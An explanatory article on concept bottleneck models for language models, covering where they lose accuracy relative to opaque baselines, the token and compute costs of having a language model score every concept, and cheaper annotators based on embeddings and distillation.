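# The Costs and Accuracy Gaps of Concept Bottlenecks for Language Models

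## What is a concept bottleneck, and where can it lose accuracy?

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that first scores its input on a list of named concepts that a person can understand, then predicts from those scores. A model that classifies film reviews as favourable or unfavourable might score the acting, storyline and cinematography, then weigh those scores. An ordinary neural network trained for the same job passes its information through hundreds or thousands of unnamed internal numbers. With a bottleneck, a person can see which scores produced a prediction, overwrite a score that looks wrong, and see how the prediction changes. Researchers developed the design mainly on images. Since 2023 they have also built it into language models, where it does well on narrow text classification but has been hard to extend beyond that.

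Face and animal recognition systems were already predicting labels from lists of attributes in 2009, before the term "concept bottleneck" existed, but end-to-end neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the approach and gave it its present form. A concept encoder g takes an input x and returns k concept scores c = g(x), one for each entry in the concept set. A prediction layer f turns the scores into a label y, so the whole model is f(g(x)), or x → c → y. Every training example includes both a label and the correct value of each concept, so training minimises two losses. The concept loss measures how far the scores are from the correct concept values, and the task loss measures how far the prediction is from the label.

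Koh and colleagues compared three orders of training. In independent training, f learns from the correct concept values and g learns separately to predict them. In sequential training g comes first, and f then learns from the scores that g really produces, mistakes included. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise

task loss + λ × concept loss,

where λ sets how strictly the scores must match their names. As λ falls to zero the concepts drop out, and what remains is the opaque baseline: the same network trained end to end for the label.

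On one task, naming the species in a bird photograph from 112 attributes such as wing colour, the opaque baseline had an error rate of 17.5%. The joint bottleneck's was 19.9%, and the sequential and independent versions' were about 24%. On the other task, grading arthritis in knee x-rays through ten clinical concepts, the joint and sequential bottlenecks did slightly better than the baseline, with a typical error of 0.418 against 0.441 on a scale from 0 to 3. The bird baseline also had a layer of 112 units, but those units were not required to mean anything, and removing the layer changed the error rate by only 0.2 percentage points. The bottlenecks' extra errors on the birds therefore came from requiring the 112 numbers to be bird attributes, rather than from squeezing the image into so few numbers.

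### One film review, step by step

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*, used acting, storyline and cinematography among their concepts for film reviews, and let each be positive, negative or unknown. Code these as +1, −1 and 0, and take an invented review: "The two leads are superb and every frame is beautiful, but the plot collapses after an hour." With weights made up for the illustration, the linear layer does this:

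| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting | +1 | 1.2 | +1.2 |
| Storyline | −1 | 3.0 | −3.0 |
| Cinematography | +1 | 0.6 | +0.6 |
| Constant term | | | −1.0 |
| Sum | | | −2.2 |

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−s), turns the sum s = −2.2 into a probability of about 10% that the review is favourable. The storyline score evidently determined this prediction. If a reader saw in the text that the critic had praised the plot and changed that score to +1, the sum would rise to 3.8 and the probability to 98%.

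If the original review also said "and I have already booked to see it again," it would be clear that the critic liked the film. But none of the three concepts covers wanting to see a film again, so the scores would stay the same and the model would still give 10%. No choice of weights could separate the two reviews, because the prediction layer would receive the same three numbers for both.

### Two ways to build one for text

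One way is to use an existing language model, without further training, as the annotator, the part of the system that produces concept scores. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, write each concept as a question, such as whether a doctor's note describes an elderly patient. A large language model answers 1 for yes or 0 for no, and a logistic regression learns one weight per answer, as in the table above. The Text Bottleneck Models of Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, also put a linear layer on top of a language model's answers.

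The other way is to train a concept layer inside a network. Tan and colleagues start from a pretrained encoder such as BERT, which turns a text into a long vector z. Koh and colleagues had resized an existing layer to k units, but z is so much longer than any concept list that shrinking it would damage what the encoder has learned about language. Tan and colleagues therefore add a layer that projects z onto the concepts, which makes the chain x → z → c → y. When they tried the three orders of training on text, joint training beat the other two on both the label and the concepts. Fine-tuning without concepts still tended to score highest on the label.

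A trained concept layer produces all its scores in one pass through a much smaller network, whereas a classifier built on questions has to query the large model for every new text. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) draw this distinction between their own method and that of Ludan and colleagues in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*. Training may still require a large model, because the layer needs concept scores to learn from. Tan and colleagues had ChatGPT label texts that lacked human concept labels, while Sun and colleagues used a small sentence-embedding model to measure the similarity between each text and a concept's name. A trained layer also only imitates the source of its training scores. If it is trained jointly with the task classifier, the task loss affects the concept scores too, and they may include information beyond what their names describe, which the literature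 calls leakage.

### What to compare it with

The accuracy gap is the opaque baseline's accuracy minus the bottleneck model's, so its size depends on the baseline chosen. For a trained concept layer, the obvious baseline is the same encoder fine-tuned for the label without the layer. Sun and colleagues fine-tune RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, as their baseline and also build their bottleneck on it.

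The accuracy lost to a bottleneck is easier to underestimate when the concept values come from questioning a large language model. The answers draw on knowledge that a small fine-tuned encoder lacks, so a bottleneck that uses GPT-4's answers might match such an encoder and still be much less accurate than GPT-4 prompted for the label directly, or than a large model fine-tuned to predict it. The fair baseline is the model that answers the questions, or one of its class.

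For text generation, the natural baseline is the same language model without the concept layer. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper from the company Guide Labs, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained two types of language model with and without a concept module, at matched amounts of computation. A generator has no single accuracy, so the gap is a difference in log loss. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual token, averaged over the text. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

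### The price of an incomplete list

Log loss also gives an exact price for missing concepts, for classifiers and generators alike. Suppose that the concept scores are correct and that the prediction layer makes the best possible use of them. The lowest average log loss that anyone can then reach is the conditional entropy H(Y|C), the uncertainty about the label Y that remains once the concepts C are known. Someone with the full text X could get down to H(Y|X). The excess loss of the bottleneck is the difference:

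H(Y|C) − H(Y|X) = I(Y;X|C).

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, the amount that the text still reveals about the label once the concepts are known. By definition it equals H(Y|C) − H(Y|X,C). Since c is computed from x, the concepts add no information about the label to someone who already has the text, so H(Y|X,C) equals H(Y|X), and the equation follows. Brown, Pocock and colleagues (2012) derived the same term in *Conditional Likelihood Maximisation* for a classifier that sees only some of its input features, and the algebra also applies to any scores computed from the input.

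Consider a case where the text settles the label completely, so that H(Y|X) = 0. Suppose that among all reviews with the same pattern of concept scores, 90% have one label and 10% the other, and that this holds for every pattern. The pattern from the film example would be one of them: the critic disliked nine of ten films with superb acting, beautiful pictures and a broken plot, and liked the tenth anyway. The best rule is to guess the majority label each time. It is right in 90% of cases, and no amount of training data will lift it higher. The best probabilities to state are 0.9 and 0.1, and they cost

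−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325 nats

per review, all of it excess, because a perfect reader of the full text would pay nothing.

Excess loss does not always reduce accuracy. Suppose one concept pattern covers two equally common kinds of text, one favourable with probability 0.99 and the other with probability 0.6. A reader of the full text and a reader of the concepts would both guess "favourable" every time, so their accuracy would be identical. But the reader of the concepts cannot distinguish the 0.99 cases from the 0.6 cases, which adds about 0.14 nats to the average loss.

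The excess can never be negative because the formula compares the best possible predictors. Real networks learn from limited data, and good concepts can make learning easier, so a bottleneck can still beat its baseline, as some did on the x-rays. There, the sequential bottleneck of Koh and colleagues needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the opaque model.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) points out that most concept models rely on an unstated assumption that I(Y;X|C) is close to zero. It argues that concept lists are usually incomplete outside benchmarks, because labeling many concepts is expensive and it is hard to know in advance which ones a task will need.

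### Three sources of loss

A bottleneck can lose accuracy because concepts are missing, because the concept scores are wrong, or because the prediction layer is too simple. Brown and colleagues split the average log loss of a classifier into the part that no model can avoid, H(Y|X), the part due to missing information, and a part for the misfit between the classifier and the best use of what it receives. Writing Ĉ for the scores that the annotator really produces, as opposed to the correct values C, one can split the middle part once more:

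average log loss = H(Y|X) + I(Y;X|C) + (H(Y|Ĉ) − H(Y|C)) + misfit.

The second term is the accuracy lost to missing concepts, and the bracket is the accuracy lost to wrong scores. The bracket is usually positive, but leakage can make it negative. Feng and colleagues give the example of a bird with no grey breast. A person would score that concept 0, but a model with continuous scores may give it 0.2 because the bird has a grey head. The 0.2 carries information about the species, which improves the prediction but makes the score harder to interpret.

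Missing concepts can greatly reduce accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga trained models on the bird photographs with only 22 attributes. A bottleneck that used only these attributes reached 47.6% accuracy, while a similar model with 500 additional unnamed units, which could carry whatever the attributes missed, reached 73.3%. The two models recognised the 22 attributes about equally well, so errors in scoring them can hardly explain the gap of nearly 26 points. For text, Bhan, Choho and colleagues address this problem in *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* with a method that keeps adding important concepts to the layer until the set is complete.

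The effect of wrong scores is easier to isolate, because an experimenter can replace them with correct values and see how much the error falls. On the knee x-rays, correcting just two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. However, a prediction layer trained on flawed scores may not work well with correct ones. In one x-ray model that Koh and colleagues trained with a very small λ, correct values made the predictions slightly worse.

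A linear prediction layer gives each concept the same weight for every input, so it can't use all the information in the concepts. A weak plot may ruin a thriller but hardly matter in a concert film, yet the storyline concept has the same weight for both, even if another concept identifies the type of film. It is unclear how much this matters in practice. When Koh and colleagues replaced a small three-layer network with a linear layer on the x-rays, accuracy stayed about the same, but correcting the concepts afterwards helped less, and they could not explain why.

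Concept bottlenecks are hard to scale because a person or a model has to score every concept on every training text. Tan and colleagues note that a human annotator may have to read the whole text to label a single concept. A language model can do the labelling instead, but its queries cost money. Choosing the concepts is also difficult. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) observes that many text bottlenecks rely on an explicit inventory or on concepts that a language model proposed, and Feng and colleagues point out that even "smoking status" can be refined endlessly. Text generation is harder still, because the model must predict the next token of any text. Designers have resorted to side channels, which carry information the list leaves out without naming it.

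## What does it cost to ask a language model about every concept on every input?

The simplest way to score K concepts with a language model is to ask K separate questions. Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, did this to predict the brain activity of people listening to stories. They had 674 yes/no questions, such as whether a sentence describes a physical action, and each question about each snippet of text took one call to the model. A prompt can also hold several questions. With q questions per prompt, N texts need

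N × ⌈K/q⌉ calls,

where ⌈K/q⌉ is K/q rounded up to a whole number.

Providers do not charge by the call, however. They charge by the token, and more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. Suppose the text is L tokens long, the instructions h, each question a and each answer b. Every call repeats the text and the instructions, whereas each question and answer occurs only once per text. The cost is therefore

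N × { price read × [⌈K/q⌉ × (L + h) + K × a] + price written × K × b }.

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues had 476 concepts and 560,000 training texts for DBpedia, a dataset of encyclopedia entries in 14 classes. Asking a language model one question per call would take 560,000 × 476 = 266,560,000 calls, which they considered impractical. Putting 20 questions in each prompt would reduce this to 24 calls per text, or 13.44 million in total, but the model would still have to read and answer all 266,560,000 questions.

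### What grouping and caching save

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*, considered a much larger case. They wanted to represent each text by the answers to thousands of yes/no questions about it, which amounts to a concept bottleneck without the prediction layer. Asking 10,000 questions, 20 per prompt, about each of the roughly 8.8 million texts in MS MARCO, a dataset used to test search engines, would take 4.4 billion calls. They estimated that this would cost $244,551 with GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI's cheap model at the time, and $7,278,566 with GPT-4o.

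Those are 2024 prices for batch processing. GPT-4o-mini cost $0.075 per million tokens read and $0.30 per million written, and GPT-4o cost $2.50 and $7.50. Together with the two totals, these prices imply about 1.86 trillion tokens read and 0.35 trillion written. The paper gives a figure of 1.5 trillion tokens, which does not fit its own totals. At other prices, the total cost would be 1.86 million times the price per million tokens read, plus 0.35 million times the price per million written. Benara and colleagues expected inference costs to keep falling rapidly, but even after a tenfold fall, a single pass over the texts with GPT-4o-mini would cost about $24,000.

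The same figures work out at about 424 tokens read and 79 written per call. That is four written tokens per answer, because the model returns a numbered list of yeses and noes, and these short answers make up 43% of the bill. To see what grouping saves, suppose that the text and instructions take up 140 of the 424 tokens and the 20 questions take up the rest. This split is invented, but it is plausible for short passages. With GPT-4o-mini and answers of the same length throughout, the formula gives:

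| Questions per prompt | Calls | Tokens read | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 billion | 13.6 trillion | $1,120,000 |
| 20 | 4.4 billion | 1.87 trillion | $245,000 |
| 100 | 880 million | 1.37 trillion | $208,000 |
| 10,000 | 8.8 million | 1.25 trillion | $199,000 |

Asking 20 questions per prompt instead of one saves more than three quarters of the money. Going from 20 to all 10,000, if a model could handle a prompt that long, would save less than another fifth. By then almost all the cost is for reading and answering the questions, which grouping doesn't reduce.

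Caching is another way to reduce the repeated computation. When a language model reads a prompt, it computes intermediate results for every token, which it can store and reuse for later prompts that begin the same way. Benara and colleagues mention caching and single-token answers as ways to partly reduce the computation. Because the model can reuse only the shared beginning of a prompt, a designer can either put the text first and reuse its results for each group of questions, or put the questions first and reuse their results for each text, but can't do both.

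The better order depends on the length of the texts. In the MS MARCO example, the questions make up two thirds of what the model reads. If cached tokens were free, reusing the questions would cut the bill from $245,000 to about $151,000, while reusing the text and instructions would only cut it to $199,000. For long documents, caching the text saves more. If a hospital note of 2,000 tokens is sent 24 times to cover 476 questions of 14 tokens each, the model reads about 54,700 tokens, and the note accounts for 48,000 of them. Caching the note would reduce the total to about 8,700. The savings will be smaller if the provider charges for cached tokens.

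How grouping affects the answers is less clear. A model writing a list generates each answer with the earlier ones in its context, so a mistake or a long run of noes might influence what follows. Feng and colleagues write that the number of concepts per prompt is limited by how many the model can reliably score at once. They settled on 10, but offer this as practical advice and give no error rate for longer lists. Sun, Huang and colleagues went up to 20 to save tokens. Anyone planning to group more than 20 questions would benefit from asking a sample of them both singly and together and counting how many answers change.

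### DBpedia in dollars and hours

The MS MARCO estimate comes to about $2.78 per million answers. If DBpedia's texts and questions are of similar length, its 266,560,000 answers would cost around $740 with GPT-4o-mini, or $22,000 with GPT-4o. The number of calls therefore overstates what it cost to label DBpedia in 2024. Labelling was too expensive for a researcher sending single questions to a top model, but affordable for one sending grouped questions to a small model, provided that the small model's answers were good enough.

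Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues ran the annotator themselves. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and had it label only 1,000 texts per dataset. Their main text gives 8.8 hours for this, but the appendix shows that only DBpedia took so long. For comparison, they timed their sentence-embedding model on every training text:

| Dataset | Concepts | Llama, 1,000 texts | Llama, per text | Embedding model, all texts |
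|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 208 | 3.4 hours | 12 seconds | 9 seconds |
| AGnews (news) | 216 | 4.3 hours | 15 seconds | 15 minutes |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 248 | 8.1 hours | 29 seconds | 1.6 hours |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia) | 476 | 8.8 hours | 32 seconds | 1.7 hours |

Yelp has about half as many concepts as DBpedia but took nearly as long, presumably because many of its reviews are long (a larger L in the cost formula) and the model had to process each review again for every question.

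Llama took 8.8 hours to label 1,000 texts, while the embedding model labeled all 560,000 DBpedia texts in 1.6 hours. At the same pace, Llama would have needed about 4,900 hours, or 204 days, to label the full dataset, roughly 3,000 times as long as the embedding model. Fine-tuning the opaque baseline on the full dataset took 9.2 hours.

The appendix does not name the hardware, so these hours can't be converted into money, and more processors would shorten them. Benara and colleagues do name their hardware, and reproducing all their experiments takes about four days on 64 AMD MI210 processors, or some 6,000 processor-hours. Their early explorations used about five times as much. They used this much computing partly because they averaged the answers of two models, each with two prompts.

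### Searching, labelling and using

A designer may have to pay for a language model to find good concepts, label the training texts, and score each new text once the system is in use. Papers on concept bottlenecks often discuss these costs together, although each cost grows for a different reason.

The Text Bottleneck Models of Ludan and colleagues search for concepts in 30 rounds. In each round, the system picks training texts that the current concepts don't distinguish, such as two restaurant reviews that both praise the food and atmosphere but give three and five stars. It prompts a language model with these examples to generate a new concept, such as menu variety, and uses a second prompt to clean up the wording. The system then trains a new prediction layer with the candidate, compares it with the old one on 100 random training texts, and keeps the concept only if the predictions improve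 by more than a set threshold. Testing a concept takes the same amount of computation whether the system keeps or rejects it.

If the model scores each candidate only on those 100 texts, the whole search takes 30 × (100 + 2) = 3,060 calls, however large the dataset. *ClinStructor* (2025), a paper on extracting structured data from clinical notes, describes each round as training on the full dataset and calls the method computationally expensive for that reason. If that is right, the number of calls would grow with the number of texts, to about 7,600 for the roughly 250 texts per dataset that Ludan and colleagues used, and to 16.8 million for a dataset the size of DBpedia.

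Feng and colleagues' model always has K concepts, usually a handful. At each step of the search, the system drops one concept and a language model proposes ten candidates to replace it. The language model then scores all ten on every training text, with one call per text, and the system uses the scores to decide whether to accept a replacement. Going through all K positions T times takes about n × T × K calls for n texts. Their experiment on predicting which heart-failure patients would return to hospital had 1,000 patients, four concepts and T = 5, which makes 20,000 calls. The language model also makes an initial pass, not included in this total, to extract key phrases from every note.

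They contrast this with the standard procedure of listing W candidate concepts in advance and scoring them all, which takes n × W calls. With 1,000 candidates and 1,000 patients, that would be a million calls, or 50 times as many. But the search puts ten questions in each prompt, while this count assumes the standard procedure asks one at a time. If the standard procedure also grouped its questions in tens, it would need 100,000 calls, five times as many as the search. The search can also find concepts that nobody would have put on the original list.

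Labelling the training set takes N × K answers from the language model, and designs with a trained concept layer, such as that of Tan and colleagues, need no more after that. A Text Bottleneck Model needs a separate prompt for each of its concepts, up to 30 of them, for every new text. Each prompt also contains a description of the concept and a guide to the possible answers. The language model must quote supporting passages too, so it processes and generates far more text than it would for a plain yes/no question.

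This last cost continues for as long as the system runs. If a new text costs as much to score as a training text, the cost of use overtakes the cost of labelling after N new texts. Scoring the 476 DBpedia concepts at the GPT-4o-mini rate costs about 0.13 cents per text. A service that classifies a million texts a day would therefore pay about $1,300 a day, or around $480,000 a year, compared with a one-time labelling cost of $740. It would probably pay more, because this estimate uses batch prices, which are for customers who can wait for their results.

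A designer can reduce this cost by discarding concepts after training. Benara and colleagues kept 29 of their 674 questions and still predicted brain responses slightly better than an older interpretable method with 985 features. They had to pay for answers to all 674 questions on the training texts to choose the 29, but each new text needs only those 29 answers. The longest list may not be worth its price on MS MARCO either. Sun, Huang and colleagues found that their text representations stopped improving noticeably at around 3,000 questions, and stopping there would reduce the estimate to about $73,000.

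Combining models increases the number of answers needed. Feng and colleagues keep the last 20 concept sets from their search and pool the predictions. Each set differs from the one before by at most one concept, so a model described as having four concepts may need up to 23 answers for every new patient.

Asking about every concept also causes a delay, which matters little during training but keeps users waiting once the model is in use. On the unnamed hardware used by Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, the 476 answers for one DBpedia entry would take about half a minute. With enough processors, sending the questions in parallel shortens the wait to that of the slowest call. The linear layer can't finish its sum until every concept with a non-zero weight has a score. Grouping questions into one call is cheaper but lengthens the wait, because a model writes its tokens one after another, and a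 numbered list of 20 answers takes about 80 tokens, whereas a single yes takes one.

### One question about the label instead

The same language model could name the class directly. For a DBpedia entry, that call would use roughly 140 tokens for the text and instructions, 50 for the names of the 14 classes and two for the answer. At the 2024 GPT-4o-mini prices, it costs about 0.0015 cents. Scoring the 476 concepts takes 24 calls and costs about 90 times as much. Even with all the questions in one prompt, the bottleneck would cost over 70 times as much as the direct answer. A fine-tuned encoder can classify the entry without any call to a large model.

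Some users find even the direct call too expensive. In *Adaptive Concept Discovery for Interpretable Few-Shot Text Classification*, Zheng, Liu and Chen (2026) write that high inference costs and a lack of interpretability limit the practical use of large language models for classifying texts from a few examples. A bottleneck that asks the model about each concept addresses the lack of interpretability but increases the inference costs.

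The added cost of a concept bottleneck depends almost entirely on the number of concepts. With the same token counts, asking five yes/no questions in a single prompt costs only about 50% more than asking for the label, so a designer with five good concepts has little reason to worry about price. Cost becomes a problem when five concepts leave out too much of what the label depends on, because each concept added to the list increases the cost of processing every new text.

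## How can concept scores be obtained more cheaply, and what is lost?

Cheaper annotators run a network once per text, rather than N × K times, and derive all the concept scores from that run, however long the concept list is. This adds errors, which may matter little for predicting a label but a great deal to someone who wants to read the scores.

### Comparing embeddings

A sentence-embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. In Automatic Concept Scoring, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues apply one such model, E, both to the text x and to the name of each concept cᵢ. The concept score is the dot product of the two vectors:

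scoreᵢ = E(cᵢ) · E(x).

A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. For N texts and K concepts, the embedding model runs N + K times instead of N × K, so on DBpedia 560,476 runs replace 266,560,000 answers. Each text then needs 476 dot products between vectors of 768 numbers, or about 366,000 multiplications, which is negligible compared with a single run of even a small network.

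However, the dot product measures how close two meanings are overall, and a text can be close to a concept that it denies. Sun, Huang and colleagues give the example of "Most people in the world like Apple" and the same sentence with "do not like". An older method that averages the vectors of single words will hardly distinguish them, because they share seven words. Sentence-embedding models take context into account and should do better, but they are trained to put related texts close together, and may do the same with a claim and its denial because both are about the same thing.

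To see what this does to a concept score, suppose that a vector has only three entries, for plot, acting and praise, and that the concept "gripping plot" has the vector (0.95, 0, 0.31). All the numbers are invented:

| Text | Vector | Score for "gripping plot" |
|---|---|---|
| "The plot grips from the start." | (0.95, 0, 0.31) | 1.00 |
| "The plot never grips." | (0.95, 0, −0.31) | 0.81 |
| "The acting is superb." | (0, 0.95, 0.31) | 0.10 |

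The review that denies the concept scores eight times as high as the one that doesn't mention the plot. A prediction layer can partly correct for this. For example, if the list also includes "dull plot", with the vector (0.95, 0, −0.31), the review that denies the plot is gripping scores 1.00 on that concept and 0.81 on "gripping plot", and the layer can use the difference to infer the critic's opinion. The classifier may then be right about the review, but a person who looked only at the 0.81 would think the critic found the plot gripping.

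Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues trained bottlenecks on these similarity scores and, for comparison, on Llama's answers for 1,000 texts per dataset. Before they corrected the similarity scores with the help of the class labels, the accuracies were:

| Dataset | Similarity scores | Llama's answers |
|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 90.1% | 92.7% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| AGnews (news topics) | 90.1% | 89.7% |
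| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 98.3% | 98.4% |

In the paper's results, the uncorrected similarity version beats the Llama version only on AGnews, and only slightly, although the paper describes it as significantly better. The similarity scores do worse on the two opinion datasets and about equally well on the two topic datasets. Embeddings may capture a text's subject better than its attitude, which would explain this pattern, but four datasets are too few to be sure. The comparison also favours similarity because Llama labelled so few texts.

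Negative scores are also hard to interpret, because they might mean that the concept is absent or that the text expresses its opposite. For this reason, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues set all negative outputs of the trained concept layer to zero. A system that discards negative scores needs a separate concept for each opposite. Tan and colleagues instead distinguish the two cases by labeling concepts as positive, negative or unknown.

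### Training a small model to copy the answers

In distillation, a large model answers the same yes/no questions for only a sample of texts, and a small model learns to reproduce its answers. Sun, Huang and colleagues call their small model MBQA, for multi-task binary question answering. Its encoder, which stays unchanged during training, turns the text into a vector. Each question has its own head, a tiny network that computes the probability of a "yes" from that vector. The score is 1 if the probability is above a threshold, normally 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

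GPT-4o-mini produced the training labels by answering each of 10,000 questions for 1,000 texts, which cost about $31. Training the heads took 36 hours on a single graphics card that rents for 8 cents an hour, and scoring all 8.8 million MS MARCO texts took another 90 hours. The total is about $41, compared with $244,551 for having GPT-4o-mini answer every question for every text. Scoring another collection of the same size would require only another 90 hours of computing, at about $7.

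Adding concepts is also cheap. Scoring MS MARCO on 2,000 questions took 48 hours, less than twice as long as scoring it on a fifth as many. Each additional question costs about a third of a cent for labels and a twentieth of a cent for computing, whereas using GPT-4o-mini to answer it for the whole collection would cost about $24.

On texts outside its training set, MBQA gives the same answer as GPT-4o-mini 96% of the time. That figure means little for a rare concept, because if a concept is present in 4% of texts, a program that always answers "no" is also right 96% of the time. Precision and recall are more informative because they focus on the "yes" answers. Precision is the share of MBQA's "yes" answers that GPT-4o-mini also gives, and recall is the share of GPT-4o-mini's "yes" answers that MBQA also gives. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and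 it is zero for an annotator that never finds the concept.

MBQA's yeses have a precision of 0.74, a recall of 0.97 and an F1 score of 0.84. These rounded figures imply roughly the following counts for the 958,734 test answers:

| | GPT-4o-mini: yes | GPT-4o-mini: no |
|---|---|---|
| MBQA: yes | 109,000 | 38,000 |
| MBQA: no | 3,000 | 808,000 |

About a quarter of MBQA's "yes" answers are wrong, but it misses very few cases where "yes" is correct. Its training loss encourages this by giving a "yes" answer about 7.5 times the weight of a "no".

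GPT-4o-mini answered yes in 12% of the test cases. Yeses are probably rarer in ordinary text, because Sun, Huang and colleagues wrote each question to fit one of 5,000 clusters of similar texts and took half of the question's 1,000 sample texts from that cluster. MBQA answers yes in about 4.5% of the cases where GPT-4o-mini answered no. If it had the same error rates on 10,000 ordinary texts, 100 of which contain a given concept, it would find 97 of them and add about 450 false yeses, so fewer than one in five of its yeses would be right.

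The real figure may be better, since 300 of the 1,000 sample texts come from neighbouring clusters and are unusually easy to confuse with the right ones. If false yeses were ten times rarer on ordinary text, about two thirds of the yeses would be right. The published scores also pool all the questions, so a few badly answered concepts could go unnoticed. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into Graph of Concept Predictors* (2026) trains a separate predictor for each concept, so a designer can trace errors to particular concepts and collect more labels for them.

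Benara and colleagues also distilled QA-Emb, their method of representing a text by a language model's answers to questions. They fine-tuned the encoder RoBERTa, with one head for each of 674 questions, on Llama-3-8B's answers about ten-word snippets of stories. This took far more labels than MBQA did, some 104 million answers on about 154,000 snippets, including those used to decide when to stop training. On two new stories, the distilled model matched 88.5% of Llama's answers, so the two differed on about 78 questions per snippet on average.

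Even so, the distilled model's answers predicted brain activity almost as well as Llama's. The predictions' average correlation with the measured responses was 0.111, compared with 0.114 using Llama's answers. It rose to 0.113 when the distilled model output probabilities instead of yes or no. Benara and colleagues explain that each prediction draws on many questions and snippets, so a single error has less effect.

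### How the errors add up

A designer cannot tell from the error rate alone how much wrong concept scores will shift the sum in the linear layer. With an error rate of 4%, a list of 476 concepts has about 19 wrong scores per text. Suppose every concept has a weight of the same size, w. If the errors are independent and equally likely to raise or lower the sum, they largely cancel and typically shift it by about √19 × w, or 4.4w. But if the annotator has mistaken the topic of a text, it may get many related concepts wrong at once. If all 19 errors push in the same direction, the sum shifts by 19w.

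Errors that cancel out still mislead someone who reads the scores as an explanation. Suppose that 20 of the 476 concepts are present in a text. At MBQA's test-set error rates, the annotator would find about 19 of them and add about 20 that are absent. About half of the concepts it reported would be wrong, even though it had judged about 96% of the 476 correctly.

These rates measure only disagreement with the large model, which can also be wrong. Benara and colleagues tested several language models on 54 datasets of yes/no questions and found fairly high accuracy on average. The models did worst at judging whether a text is about mathematical research. Many of the texts on other subjects came from fields such as chemistry and contained numbers and mathematical notation, so the models answered yes to most of them and did little better than chance. An annotator distilled from such a model would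 learn the same mistake.

### Labelling a corpus of 11 billion passages

Madsen and colleagues needed concept labels for the entire training corpus of a language model. They divided its 1.5 trillion tokens into about 11 billion chunks of a few sentences each, and had 33,732 possible labels. Asking about every pair of chunk and label separately would take 3.7 × 10¹⁴ queries. Even with grouped questions, the answers would cost about a billion dollars at the rate estimated for GPT-4o-mini on MS MARCO.

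Their annotator, part of a labelling system called Atlas, has an encoder with 0.6 billion parameters that processes each chunk once. About 33,600 of the labels are content concepts, which the annotator scores by taking the dot product of the chunk's vector with a vector for each concept. Automatic Concept Scoring does much the same, but here training can improve the match. Madsen and colleagues had found that simply comparing embeddings worked surprisingly well for common concepts, and they wanted to do better on rare ones. The annotator uses ordinary linear classifiers for the other labels, which cover tone, references to demographic groups and topics related to AI alignment.

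To create the training labels, a language model wrote free-form tags for a sample of chunks instead of answering yes/no questions, and the Atlas system matched the tags to entries in its concept library. Madsen and colleagues trained the annotator on about 2.3 million chunks, selected to include enough examples of rare concepts, and kept 597,000 for testing.

This cheap labelling method produces only positive labels. A tag is evidence that a concept is present, but a missing tag may just mean that the model omitted it. In one sample passage, a cartoon character teaches another how to fish. The tags include fishing techniques and the use of lures, but nothing about teaching. If training treated every missing label as a "no", the annotator would learn that this passage has nothing to do with teaching. If training ignored the missing labels, the annotator could get a perfect score by assigning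 every concept to every chunk. Madsen and colleagues therefore combine a loss on the positive labels with a second loss that penalises overconfident predictions on the rest.

Positive-only labels also make precision misleading, because a correct prediction of "teaching" would count as an error. Madsen and colleagues instead had a language model rate each predicted concept's relevance to its chunk from 1 to 5, where 2 means the concept is at least minimally present. The annotator's predictions averaged 2.94, compared with 3.50 for the kind of labels it was trained on. Madsen and colleagues suggest that the predictions were rated lower because of the positive-only training and the caps on how many concepts of each kind a chunk can receive.

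The number of predictions may also contribute to the drop. The judge rated about eight predicted concepts per test chunk but only about four original labels, and a longer list is likely to include more marginal concepts. The drop also seems larger for common concepts than for rare ones. The typical concept has an average rating of about 3.3, so the concepts that the annotator predicts most often must be pulling the overall mean down to 2.94. The original labels show no such difference.

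Madsen and colleagues consider the annotator's output acceptable for the great majority of chunks because 95.5% have an average rating of at least 2. This test is weak, since a chunk with eight concepts rated 4, 4, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 would pass even though half of its concepts are absent. But the judge may be too strict, since people who rated samples of the tags and original labels gave scores about 0.4 points higher than it did.

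The ratings don't cover concepts that the annotator missed, because the judge saw only the annotator's predictions. These omissions affect the language model trained on the labels, because its concept loss treats every concept that the annotator did not assign to a chunk as absent. If the model correctly detects teaching in the fishing passage but the annotator did not, training will penalize the correct prediction.

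### Asking fewer questions

A designer can also shorten the concept list. Benara and colleagues chose their 29 questions from 674 by fitting a linear model with an elastic-net penalty, which forces the weights of less useful questions to exactly zero. Dropping 96% of the questions lowered the correlation by about a tenth, from about 0.136 to 0.122, for the one listener whose results they report in this comparison.

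Benara and colleagues also tried a cheaper method that drops questions before any are answered. For each of four classification datasets, they asked GPT-4 which of 100 questions were relevant to the task, and it kept about 26 on average. They measured how much farther apart texts from different classes were than texts from the same class, and dropping the other questions doubled this figure from 0.095 to 0.191. The 100 questions covered all four datasets, so many were easy to rule out for any one of them.

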